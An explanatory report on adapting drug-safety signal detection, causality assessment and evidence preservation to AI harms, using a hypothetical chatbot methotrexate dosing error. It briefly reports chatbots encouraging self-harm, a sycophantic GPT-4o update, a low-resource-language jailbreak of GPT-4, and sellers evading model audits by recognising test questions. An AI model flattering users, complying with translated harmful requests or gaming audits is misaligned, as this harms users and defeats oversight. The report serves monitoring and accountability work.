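PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (12 / 200) / (60 / 5,000) = 5.0

Self-harm is thus five times as common in reports on Model X as in reports on its rivals. Analysts often flag a model-harm pair if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the model and the harm were unrelated, in which case a value of 4 or more would occur a little less than one time in twenty. For Model X, chi-squared is about 32. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* applies these thresholds to cancer drugs, but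 notes that no standard is universally accepted.

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares the number of self-harm reports with the number of other reports:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 / 188) / (60 / 4,940) ≈ 5.3

The usual rule flags a pair if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the ROR's 95 percent confidence interval is above 1. The interval runs from e<sup>ln(ROR) − 1.96s</sup> to e<sup>ln(ROR) + 1.96s</sup>, where s = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d). For Model X, the interval is 2.8 to 9.9.

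The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses the *information component* (IC). It starts from the number of self-harm reports Model X would have if self-harm were as common in its reports as in the whole database:

Expected = 200 × 72 / 5,200 ≈ 2.8

IC = log<sub>2</sub>[(12 + 0.5) / (2.8 + 0.5)] ≈ 1.9

An IC of 1 means about twice as many reports as expected, and an IC of 2 about four times as many. The added halves shrink the result when the numbers are tiny. If a database had one report of a pair where 0.01 was expected, the raw ratio would be 100, but the halves reduce it to about 3.

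The centre's rule flags a pair if the lower end of the IC's 95 percent interval is above zero. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, approximates that lower end as IC − 3.3 / √(a + 0.5) − 2 / (a + 0.5)<sup>1.5</sup>. For Model X this gives about 1.0, so it is flagged again.

The method can only find a product that is worse than the products it is compared with. If every model gave the wrong methotrexate dose equally often, each would have a PRR of about 1 and the method would flag none of them.

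### The same reports in ten countries

Now suppose the 5,200 reports come from ten countries of equal size that don't share their data. Each country has 20 reports on Model X and 500 on other models, and six of those 500 concern self-harm. Of the 12 self-harm reports on Model X, eight countries have one each and two countries have two each.

| | All ten together | A country with two cases | A country with one case |
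|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on Model X | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, about self-harm | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected number | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PRR | 5.0 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| IC | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Lower end of the IC's interval | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.8 |

No country reaches the minimum of three reports, and no country's IC is clearly above zero. The PRR is high in every country, but it is unreliable with so few cases. Even if Model X were no worse than its rivals, about one country in five would have at least one self-harm report on it by chance. If an official raised the alarm each time, ministers would soon stop paying attention. The countries can detect the pattern only by pooling their reports.

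### What VigiBase gives a small country

Countries share their reports of reactions to medicines through VigiBase, WHO's database. They code the reports with the same two dictionaries, one for drugs and one for reactions. Without the drug dictionary, a computer would count cases for "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" separately, even though they are the same drug.

The Uppsala centre assesses only some flagged pairs in depth. According to *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*, assessors first remove pairs where doctors already know about the reaction or the reports have another obvious explanation. Experts then study the remaining cases and search the literature.

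Even large countries gain from pooling reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted about 890,000 reports in Japan's national database but about 985,000 different drug–event pairs. They flagged a pair only if it had at least five reports, and they think Japan's share of flagged pairs is probably low because so many pairs had fewer. A country with a few hundred reports a year has almost no chance of finding a rare reaction by itself.

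UMC's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* explains that a member country gets access to the centre's tools and expertise in return for regularly sending in its reports. A national centre with two puzzling cases can search the database for the same drug and reaction in other countries. It can also learn of a danger before any local doctor reports it.

The benefits of pooling reports are uneven. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, Panajotovikj and Mestres find that only 1.6 percent come from WHO's African Region. Pooling works best for harms that occur everywhere, and a harm confined to one region can go unnoticed among millions of reports from elsewhere. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes a partial remedy from a European project called PROTECT, in which researchers detected signals better when they analysed subgroups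 of reports by patients' age and country of origin.

AI has no equivalent of VigiBase. The public incident databases pool news stories, and nobody collects reports from national contact points because hardly any countries have one. Countries that share a language could start with a common form and a spreadsheet. It would help to analyse the reports by language, since a model may give the right dose of a medicine in English but the wrong one in Hausa. The hardest part would probably be maintaining the dictionary of products, because users report the name of an app, and somebody would have to record which model each app was using and when.

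### How often the flags are right

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested the PRR on 15 new drugs in Britain's database. The method flagged 481 drug–event pairs, of which 339 (70 percent) were known side effects, 62 (13 percent) were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 80 (17 percent) needed further investigation. The share of false alarms was therefore between 13 and 30 percent. This is encouraging, but the test covered only flagged pairs, so it could not show how many harms the method missed.

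Large databases produce far more flags than anyone can read. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that about 1.2 million drug-event pairs in VigiBase, 16 percent of the total, crossed their threshold. Regulators have to filter the flags before people look at the cases.

The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) shows how much review is still needed after such filtering. In 2025 the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, about two-thirds of which came from screening its own database. They closed 894 (74 percent) as not valid and sent 33 (less than 3 percent) to the EU's drug safety committee. The rest were still under review or observation. The 894 included reactions that doctors already knew about, so not all were false alarms. Even so, the agency needs a team of specialists to find a few dozen signals for the committee to consider.

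Using a different formula would not reduce this work much. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison of several methods across national, international and company databases. No method was best everywhere, and methods that caught more real harms often raised more false alarms. The PROTECT researchers concluded that a regulator can choose the easiest statistic to use, and should set the threshold according to how early it wants a warning and how many staff it has. An AI contact point with one analyst might investigate after two reports of a death, but wait for twenty reports of rude answers before investigating those.

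### Publicity, masking and duplicates

News coverage can change the number of reports even when the product has not changed. If a television programme about Model X led 12 more people to report that it had encouraged self-harm, the PRR would rise from 5.0 to 9.4. The new reports might all be true, since most harms go unreported, but the model would look worse only because the programme had prompted more people to report.

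*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single blog post can start news coverage. The AI Incident Database published a post saying that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) had become "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about the "industrial scale" of deepfake fraud and attributed the finding to a study.

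Publicity about one product can also hide the harms of another, which statisticians call *masking*. Suppose a scandal about Model Y adds 240 self-harm reports to the database. The other models now have 300 such reports out of 5,240, and Model X's PRR falls from 5.0 to about 1.05. Model X is as dangerous as before, but the computer no longer flags it. Medicine faced this problem on a large scale during the pandemic, when databases received huge numbers of reports on COVID-19 vaccines. These reports still make up 14 percent of VigiBase and 58 percent of the main American vaccine database, so Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded them when looking for flags. An analyst of AI reports could similarly calculate the PRR with and without Model Y.

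Duplicates are especially misleading when there are few reports. A family, a doctor and a teacher may each report the same death. If the 12 reports on Model X described only four incidents, the PRR would fall to 1.7, below the usual threshold.

Finding duplicates is hard even for experts. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, tested a new program for VigiBase. When it identified two drug reports as duplicates, it was right 54 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for an older program. It found between 40 and 86 percent of the known duplicates, depending on the test set. The older program was also more likely to mistake separate cases for duplicates when they came from a country that sent few reports, because it treated a shared rare country as strong evidence of a match. Reports of AI harm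 could be easier to match if the app attached the conversation, since two copies of the same conversation would be identical.

### Separating harm from use

Disproportionality analysis also doesn't account for how many people use a model. Model X's 12 reports could come from ten thousand users or ten million. The PRR can also rise when no harm has become more common. If the developer fixed a billing error that accounted for 100 of the 200 reports, self-harm would make up 12 of the remaining 100 and the PRR would double to 10.

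*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to supply the missing figure by estimating the amount of harm and the *exposure*, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to happen, in each of two periods. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use. If exposure is rising, the harm is "escalating" when harm per use also rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If exposure is falling, the harm is "concentrating" when harm per use rises and "receding" when it falls. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the harm is "unclassifiable".

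The main test concerned Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to estimates of how many Americans used any chatbot each month. OpenAI had also published how often different versions of ChatGPT responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers used these rates to estimate that the default model gave an undesired response 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that.

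| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The result was "mitigating" because each conversation had become safer, even though about 1.6 million more went badly. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, "mitigating" received a weight of 59 percent, "unclassifiable" 32 percent and "escalating" 10 percent.

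The totals are probably too high, because the failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, and the model presumably did better in ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is doubtful for apps that imitate a friend or partner. These apps are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The direction of the trend is more believable than the totals, because an error that affects both years equally cancels out.

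Relying on news reports would have produced a much more confusing result. The researchers used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each described a broad pattern. One of these entries was OpenAI's own statement about its users.

The framework worked better for driverless cars, where American law requires companies to report certain crashes. Crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. The crash rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles. The researchers could not classify three other harms: AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. Criminals do not disclose how many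 attacks they attempt, and nobody keeps a full count of how often American police use facial recognition.

An importing country would struggle to repeat the chatbot calculation, which requires the number of local users, because developers rarely publish this figure for small countries. A few questions in an existing household survey could provide a rough estimate: which apps people use, how often, and whether they ask about their health. If the country could request one thing from a developer, monthly user numbers by country and language would be a good choice. They reveal nothing about individuals and would make every later report easier to interpret.

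### Borrowing the phases of an epidemic

Abraham and colleagues approach the lack of data differently. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not wait for accurate case counts, so they divided outbreaks into phases and matched their measures to each one. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI harm:

1. No recorded cases.
2. Rare cases.
3. Rapid growth, with no effective controls.
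4. A persistently high level, with no effective controls.
5. A persistent but lower level, with controls that work.
6. Rare cases, with controls that work.

A harm in the second phase might need only monitoring, while one in the third might justify mandatory reports and audits.

The researchers tested whether software could identify the phase from news-based reports. They used data on driverless cars in California, where companies must report collisions to the state within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect match). The software put both sets of data in the same phase in only 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

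This is a serious warning for a country that relies on the public databases, although the comparison makes them look slightly worse than they are. Companies have to report minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, so the two counts measure partly different things. The databases may still be reasonably good at recording the worst crashes.

Abraham and colleagues then read the news-based reports themselves and picked out the events that had changed the level of risk, such as the arrival and departure of the robotaxi company Cruise. They conclude that informed experts can judge the phase when software cannot. Their evidence is thin, because they had already analysed the state's records and did not ask an independent panel to try.

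Their other test covered 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. No official count of deepfakes exists, so the researchers used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute for exposure. After adjusting for this and for public interest in deepfakes, the software found a sharp rise in March 2022 that had not reversed 43 months later. The full six-phase rules classed this period as under control, but the researchers overruled that label because they knew of no measure that had broadly reduced deepfake harm. They were probably right to, but the phase therefore depended on their judgement as much as on the data. Officials in an importing country could make the same kind of judgement without the software, as long as they wrote down their reasons.

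### Evidence that needs no reports

Countries can also look for harm without waiting for anyone to report it. The most direct way is to test the apps people use, in the languages they speak. Developers do most of their testing in a few widely spoken languages, and their safeguards may be weaker in others. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79 percent of the requests, at least one translation got GPT-4 to comply. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may do much better, but an importing country can test them in its own languages.

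A pharmacist could write fifty questions about common medicines and ask the most popular apps every month. Each question would need many repeats, because a model's answers vary. If an app gives the wrong methotrexate dose one time in a hundred, ten attempts have about a 90 percent chance of missing the error, while about 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. A script can do this in an afternoon. The main weakness of testing is that it finds only harms the tester has thought of.

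Existing complaints are another source. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, and about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. That is only 6 percent, but many victims can't tell whether a voice or video was fake. The 2025 report was the centre's first with a separate section on AI, so a trend will take several years to appear. Consumer agencies, telecoms regulators and central banks in importing countries have similar files, which could be searched for the names of the main apps.

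Hospital records can reveal harms that no doctor has reported. Since the 1990s, American researchers have used data from health insurers to look for side effects of vaccines, through the Vaccine Safety Datalink. A health ministry with electronic records could look for a rise in methotrexate poisoning in the same way. However, the records would not show whether anyone had used a chatbot. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* warns that methods that find well-known side effects may be worse at finding new ones, because doctors record the two differently. Many of the poorest countries do not have electronic records to search.

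Banks' records are more promising because they show decisions as well as outcomes. If a lender starts using a foreign model to score loan applications, its supervisor can compare refusals by district before and after the change. This works even if rejected applicants do not know that a model was involved, and the supervisor can usually inspect the files under its existing powers.

### Models that change faster than the reports arrive

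Some of the statistical methods in this section may not suit AI. A chatbot may run on the same model for only a few months, and people keep finding new uses for chatbots. By the time a country has enough reports to flag a harm, the model that caused it may no longer be in use.

OpenAI's figures on self-harm support this objection. If the estimates above are roughly right, ChatGPT's failure rate in difficult conversations fell from 60 to 8 percent between July and October 2025. Reports filed under "ChatGPT" that year cover several products with very different risks, and a single PRR for all of them would not describe any of them well.

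Splitting the reports by version solves that problem but leaves fewer in each group. If Model X's reports came evenly from three versions, each would have about 67 reports, four of them about self-harm. The PRR rule would still flag every version, but the IC would not, because the lower end of its interval would fall just below zero. With six versions, each would have only two self-harm reports, and the PRR rule would not flag them either.

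Reporting delays also make a signal harder to find. According to Abraham and colleagues, driverless-car incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database, while deepfake incidents since 2021 took a median of one day. Reports sent directly from a clinic to a national contact point should take closer to one day, but ten countries would still need time to combine their data.

The objection is strong for faults that appear in only one version. Analysts will usually find those faster from a single well-documented report and a search of the company's logs than from any statistic. The objection is weaker for problems that last through many versions, such as poor knowledge of a small language or a tendency to agree with distressed users. The instructions that a local company adds to a model may also stay the same when the model changes. Analysts can look for lasting problems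 by grouping reports by app, developer or language instead of by version.

A late flag can still be useful, because staff can easily check whether a new version of the model has the same fault by asking it the same question a few hundred times. To do that, they need the user's exact words.

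## Which model did it, and did it cause the harm

If the hospital doctor reports the methotrexate case and the nurse remembers the app, the contact point has a patient, a date and the name of a product. Somebody then has to establish which model and version produced the answer, whether the answer caused the illness, and which company is responsible. These questions need different evidence. The logs might show which model answered the nurse, but not whether the nurse relied on the answer. The treatment card and the nurse's account might prove that the app led to the overdose even if nobody knows which model the app used.

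### Batch numbers and device identifiers

Medicine uses labels to identify products. A batch number links a box of tablets to one production run. Many medical devices carry a *unique device identifier*. *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* explains that one part of it identifies the product and its manufacturer, and the other gives details such as the lot number and expiry date. With both parts, a regulator can tell a design fault from a fault in one lot.

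The label helps only if somebody copies it into the report. GaBI Online's *AE reporting for biologicals* describes a study of 4,703 insulin reports in the FDA's database, with data up to 2013. Only 37 percent included a lot number. In 16 percent, the drug's name was too vague to identify the manufacturer, and most of those had no lot number either. *Initial Results of a Prospective Study*, which followed medicines made from blood plasma through a hospital, found no brand name or batch number in any of the patient files studied. Nurses generally threw the package away soon after use, and in three of four reports of harm nobody could identify the batch.

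Poor records matter most when a product changes but its name does not. Between 1998 and 2004, a rare and severe anaemia, in which antibodies stop the body from making red blood cells, became more common in Europe. Investigators traced the increase to a change in the manufacturing of Eprex, itself a drug for anaemia. Only three drugs of this type were on the market, but *Biosimilars 101* reports that identifying the one responsible was still slow and difficult.

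### Why nobody may know which model answered

Hosted models change in a similar way, and much more often. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the cause of this behaviour was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

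A chatbot's behavior can also change while its model stays the same. In May 2025 somebody altered the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A useful record of a chatbot's version therefore has to include the instructions and filters around the model.

Developers often offer a model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one release. The developer can redirect an undated name to a newer release at any time, so an app that uses an undated name may switch models without its maker doing anything. If the company in the capital also routes easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model, no single model produces all of the app's answers. If the company gets access through a reseller, it may even be wrong about which model it is buying.

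### Testing which model an interface serves

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models to people who find the official service too expensive or cannot get it in their country. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. Between September and December 2025, they tested three popular resellers that each sold the same eight models, for a total of 24 interfaces.

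Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that recognises a model by its answers, much as a fingerprint identifies a person. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a set of questions that different models tend to answer differently.
2. Put the questions to many known models and train the program to turn each model's answers into a list of numbers, its fingerprint.
3. Put the same questions to the suspect interface and turn its answers into numbers too.
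4. Measure the distance between the new fingerprint and each known one. The nearest known model is the program's best guess.
5. Flag the interface if the nearest model is not the one advertised, or if the distance is more than 1.25 times what the official service produces.

In the last step, for example, the official GPT-5-mini service had an average distance of 14.57 from the stored fingerprint. One reseller's version was still closest to GPT-5-mini, but at a distance of 18.63, or 1.28 times as far.

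Eleven of the 24 interfaces (46 percent) failed because their answers were closest to those of a different model. Three more gave answers that were closest to the right model's but still suspiciously different. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. Two resellers seemed to give customers an upgrade, supplying Gemini 2.5 Flash to those who had ordered the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Customers who paid more did not get answers more faithful to the model they had ordered.

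Zhang and colleagues measured LLMmap's errors by building six interfaces, three that served the advertised model and three that secretly served another. LLMmap falsely reported a substitution in 3 percent of trials and missed a real one in 5 percent. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers could come from the same source, had corresponding error rates of 4.7 and 18.7 percent.

A failed test is stronger evidence when substitution is more common. Suppose an inspector tests 10,000 apps, of which 100 use a substitute. LLMmap would catch 95 of these but also flag 297 of the other 9,900, so only 24 percent of the flagged apps would actually use a substitute. If half of the apps used a substitute, 97 percent of the flags would be correct. A regulator should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to ask for the company's invoices, rather than as proof.

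The program also can't identify models outside its collection. It found that the "GPT-5" sold by two resellers was closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the resellers' versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small should have done far worse, so the resellers were probably using a model that wasn't in the collection.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee quality either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off most of the model's reasoning to save money. If the clinic's app ran on a service like this, the developer could test the nurse's question on its own servers, get the right dose every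 time, and honestly reply that its model was fine.

A dishonest seller may try to evade the tests by recognising test questions and treating them differently, or by mixing the real model's answers with a substitute's (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). Auditing is easier when the developer has published the weights, because the auditor can run a genuine copy for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test of this kind that can detect even a compressed version of the same model.

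These methods show which model an app is using today, which is their main weakness when the harm is in the past. The contact point could partly solve this by testing the country's most popular apps every week and keeping the results, so that it has a dated record of when each app seemed to change models. The match might be less reliable than in the study, because an app's own instructions also affect its answers.

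### An undisclosed base model

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a user found out within hours by intercepting the tool's requests, one of which contained a model identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5".

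The story is true. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported Cursor's confirmation on 23 March, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5 further. Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised arrangement with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, so Cursor had not stolen anything.

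Cursor also said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute that went into Composer 2. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as the provider of the result if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. By Cursor's figure, it used about three times that model's training compute. If Composer 2 told a nurse the wrong dose, Cursor would therefore be the company to approach, and Moonshot might have no record of the conversation.

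Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry other companies are relying on Chinese models without realising it. Interception will not always reveal these models. It worked on Cursor because the identifier was in a request that left the user's computer, and the company soon stopped exposing it. If the clinic's app sends each question to a server in the capital, which then calls the foreign model, someone monitoring traffic from the nurse's phone sees only the server's address. It would be more reliable to require companies that sell AI products to tell a regulator which base model they use, in confidence if necessary.

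### How doctors judge cause

Many pharmacovigilance centres use the WHO-UMC system, which sorts reports of suspected reactions into six categories. Assessors consider when the harm began, what else could explain it, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took it again. The right-hand column of this table adapts the categories to the claim that the app's answer led to the methotrexate overdose.

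| Category | For a medicine | For the app's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the harm, it eased when the patient stopped the drug, and it is a specific, recognisable effect. If needed, restarting the drug brought it back. | A log shows the answer, replays reproduce it, and the nurse and the card confirm where the dose came from. |
| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the harm eased after stopping. | A photograph shows the answer, and the nurse confirms copying it. |
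| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the harm. | The nurse remembers asking the app, but nobody kept the answer. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation. | The nurse filled in the card before opening the app. |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining it. | The company is still searching its logs. |
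| Unassessable | The information is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can supply more. | The logs are gone, and nobody can reach the nurse. |

Both columns depend on judgement, so two experts can put the same case in different categories. Researchers in Toronto published the *Naranjo scale* in 1981 to make assessments more consistent. Assessors answer ten questions and add up the points, scoring zero for anything unknown. Suppose the methotrexate patient recovers after doctors stop the tablets, and they find no other explanation for the illness.

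| Question | Yes | No | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| Did the harm begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes, +2 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| Did the harm return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried, 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain the harm? | −1 | +2 | No, +2 |
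| Did the harm return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried, 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic amount of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Not tested, 0 |
| Did the harm vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No, 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the harm? | +1 | 0 | Yes, a blood count, +1 |

The total is 7, so even this textbook poisoning counts only as "probable". A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". Doctors call stopping a drug *dechallenge* and restarting it *rechallenge*. If the harm returns on rechallenge, that is strong evidence, because the same coincidence is unlikely to happen twice. Rechallenge could raise the score here to 9, but no doctor would put the patient back on daily methotrexate as a test.

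The score also covers only the link between the tablets and the illness. For the app to have caused the harm, the model must have given the wrong dose and the nurse must have relied on it. Perhaps the nurse already believed that patients take methotrexate daily, or wrote the wrong instruction by mistake. Investigators could check the nurse's earlier methotrexate cards. If the nurse wrote "once a week" on all of them, the app becomes a much more likely explanation. It need not be the only cause, since a pharmacist who read the card could have prevented the overdose.

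Assessors need at least to know when things happened, and reports often leave this out. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that only half of the American reports it covered, all about diabetes drugs, gave the date of the event. A missing date is an even bigger problem in a report about AI, because the date and time also have to serve in place of a batch number.

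### Replaying the prompt

Investigators can send the model the nurse's question hundreds more times and count the wrong answers without hurting anybody, whereas doctors rarely dare to re-expose a patient to the suspected cause of a harm.

If the model gives the wrong dose in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no wrong answer in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure that occurs in 1 percent of runs, a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires:

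0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Investigators therefore need 299 replays. The number rises quickly as the failure becomes rarer.

| Share of runs that fail | Replays needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

A model can pass every replay and still give wrong answers in use. If 299 replays produce no wrong answer, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, but it could still be 0.5 percent. If the country's clinics asked about methotrexate 20,000 times a year, they would get 100 wrong answers at that rate.

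The formula assumes that each run is an independent attempt by the same system. Ezell and colleagues say that reconstructing an incident requires details such as the exact version, the random seed and the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's answers vary. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so 299 replays reveal little more than one would. An app may also save its answers to common questions and resend them, in which case a replay is not a new attempt.

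The version the nurse used must also still exist. If the developer has replaced it, 299 correct answers from the new model are no evidence about the old one. Hip implant manufacturers have a similar problem. *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* reports that they often could not examine the suspect implant because they never received it. An AI developer can avoid this problem by storing the old weights, which costs little compared with training them. Only the developer can do this unless it has published those weights.

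Replays can also help settle responsibility. Suppose investigators send the question 300 times with the app's instructions and 300 times without them, and get twelve wrong doses with the instructions and none without. If the instructions made no difference, the chance of all twelve occurring with them would be 1 in 4,096. The company in the capital would then need to fix the app's instructions. If wrong doses were equally common with and without the instructions, the fault would lie in the model, and the developer would have to correct it. Both companies may still share the blame, for example if the developer had warned against medical use and the company in the capital ignored the warning.

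Even a perfect replay shows only what the model tends to do. To prove what answer the nurse received from it at about 10 a.m. on 3 March, investigators need a record of that conversation.

### Who holds the evidence

The clinic could have kept a photograph of the screen, which would show the time, the question and the answer. The company in the capital could have kept nearly everything else by logging five things for each answer:

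- the time, including the time zone;
- the model identifier, meaning the name the app requested and the name that came back, with the supplier and the request number;
- the prompt, including earlier messages and the app's own instructions;
- the settings, such as the temperature and any limit on reasoning;
- the output, both as the model wrote it and as the nurse saw it.

If the company buys from a reseller, the identifier is only the reseller's claim about which model it supplied, but it is worth keeping because it shows what the company thought it was buying. For organisations that use AI, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises logging session numbers, which link a series of actions. In a clinic with one shared tablet computer, a session number could separate the methotrexate question from everything else the staff asked that morning.

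| Evidence | Clinic | Company in the capital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and time | With a photograph | If it keeps logs | Until it deletes its logs |
| Model identifier and request number | Only if the app shows them | If it keeps logs | Until it deletes its logs |
| The app's instructions and settings | No | Yes | Until it deletes its logs |
| Exact version, filters and routing behind the model's name | No | No | Yes |
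| Full record of the model's reasoning | No | Rarely | Until it deletes its logs |
| What changed between versions | No | Only what the developer announces | Yes |
| A working copy of a retired version | No | No | If it kept one |
| Treatment card | Yes | No | No |

Only the developer can show exactly what ran under a model's name on a given day and test a retired version, unless another company hosts the model from published weights. In that case, the host controls the logs and the routing.

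### How long to keep the logs

Most of this evidence has to exist before anything goes wrong. A document on incident response hosted by NIST, the American standards agency, lists prompt logs and model version history among the records that AI companies' customers do not have. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on an online forum, recommends that the company secure its logs and record the model versions within six hours of the incident becoming known, before anyone settles on an explanation.

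The clinic's case moves more slowly. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they broke its usage policies. If the clinic's developer had the same policy, it would delete the nurse's conversation on about 2 April. The patient reached hospital eleven days after the question. That leaves 19 days for a doctor to suspect the app, the report to reach the contact point and somebody to contact the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. If the company in the capital had such a contract and kept no logs of its own, the conversation would have been lost at once.

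Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a set initial period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They suggest keeping logs longer in settings where harm is more likely or could be more severe, presumably including medical advice. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Companies must normally keep those logs for at least six months. But the EU has postponed these rules, and a general chatbot may not count as high-risk.

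GovAI called for rules on preserving data in September 2026. Two other proposals from that summer would also preserve data, but neither would have saved the record of one wrong dose because they focus on other kinds of incident. MINT Research (2026) describes an American plan under which the government could order large developers to preserve a model's weights and operating data. Its triggers include a loss of control over the model and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars in damage. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports on a draft industry agreement whose members would preserve prompts, records of an agent's actions, and the identities and permissions it used. The agreement concentrates on unauthorised access to computer systems and breaches of confidential information.

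GovAI also wants more reliable *agent attribution*, the ability to trace an action to the AI agent that took it and to whoever is responsible for that agent. The nurse knew which app was open, but if an agent breaks into the hospital's website, the hospital may see only strange requests from a rented server. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One way to apply them would be to give each agent an identifier that websites can read and trace. A criminal could remove the identifier, and a malfunctioning agent might lose it, so developers would also need logs they can search for visits to a particular website at a particular time.

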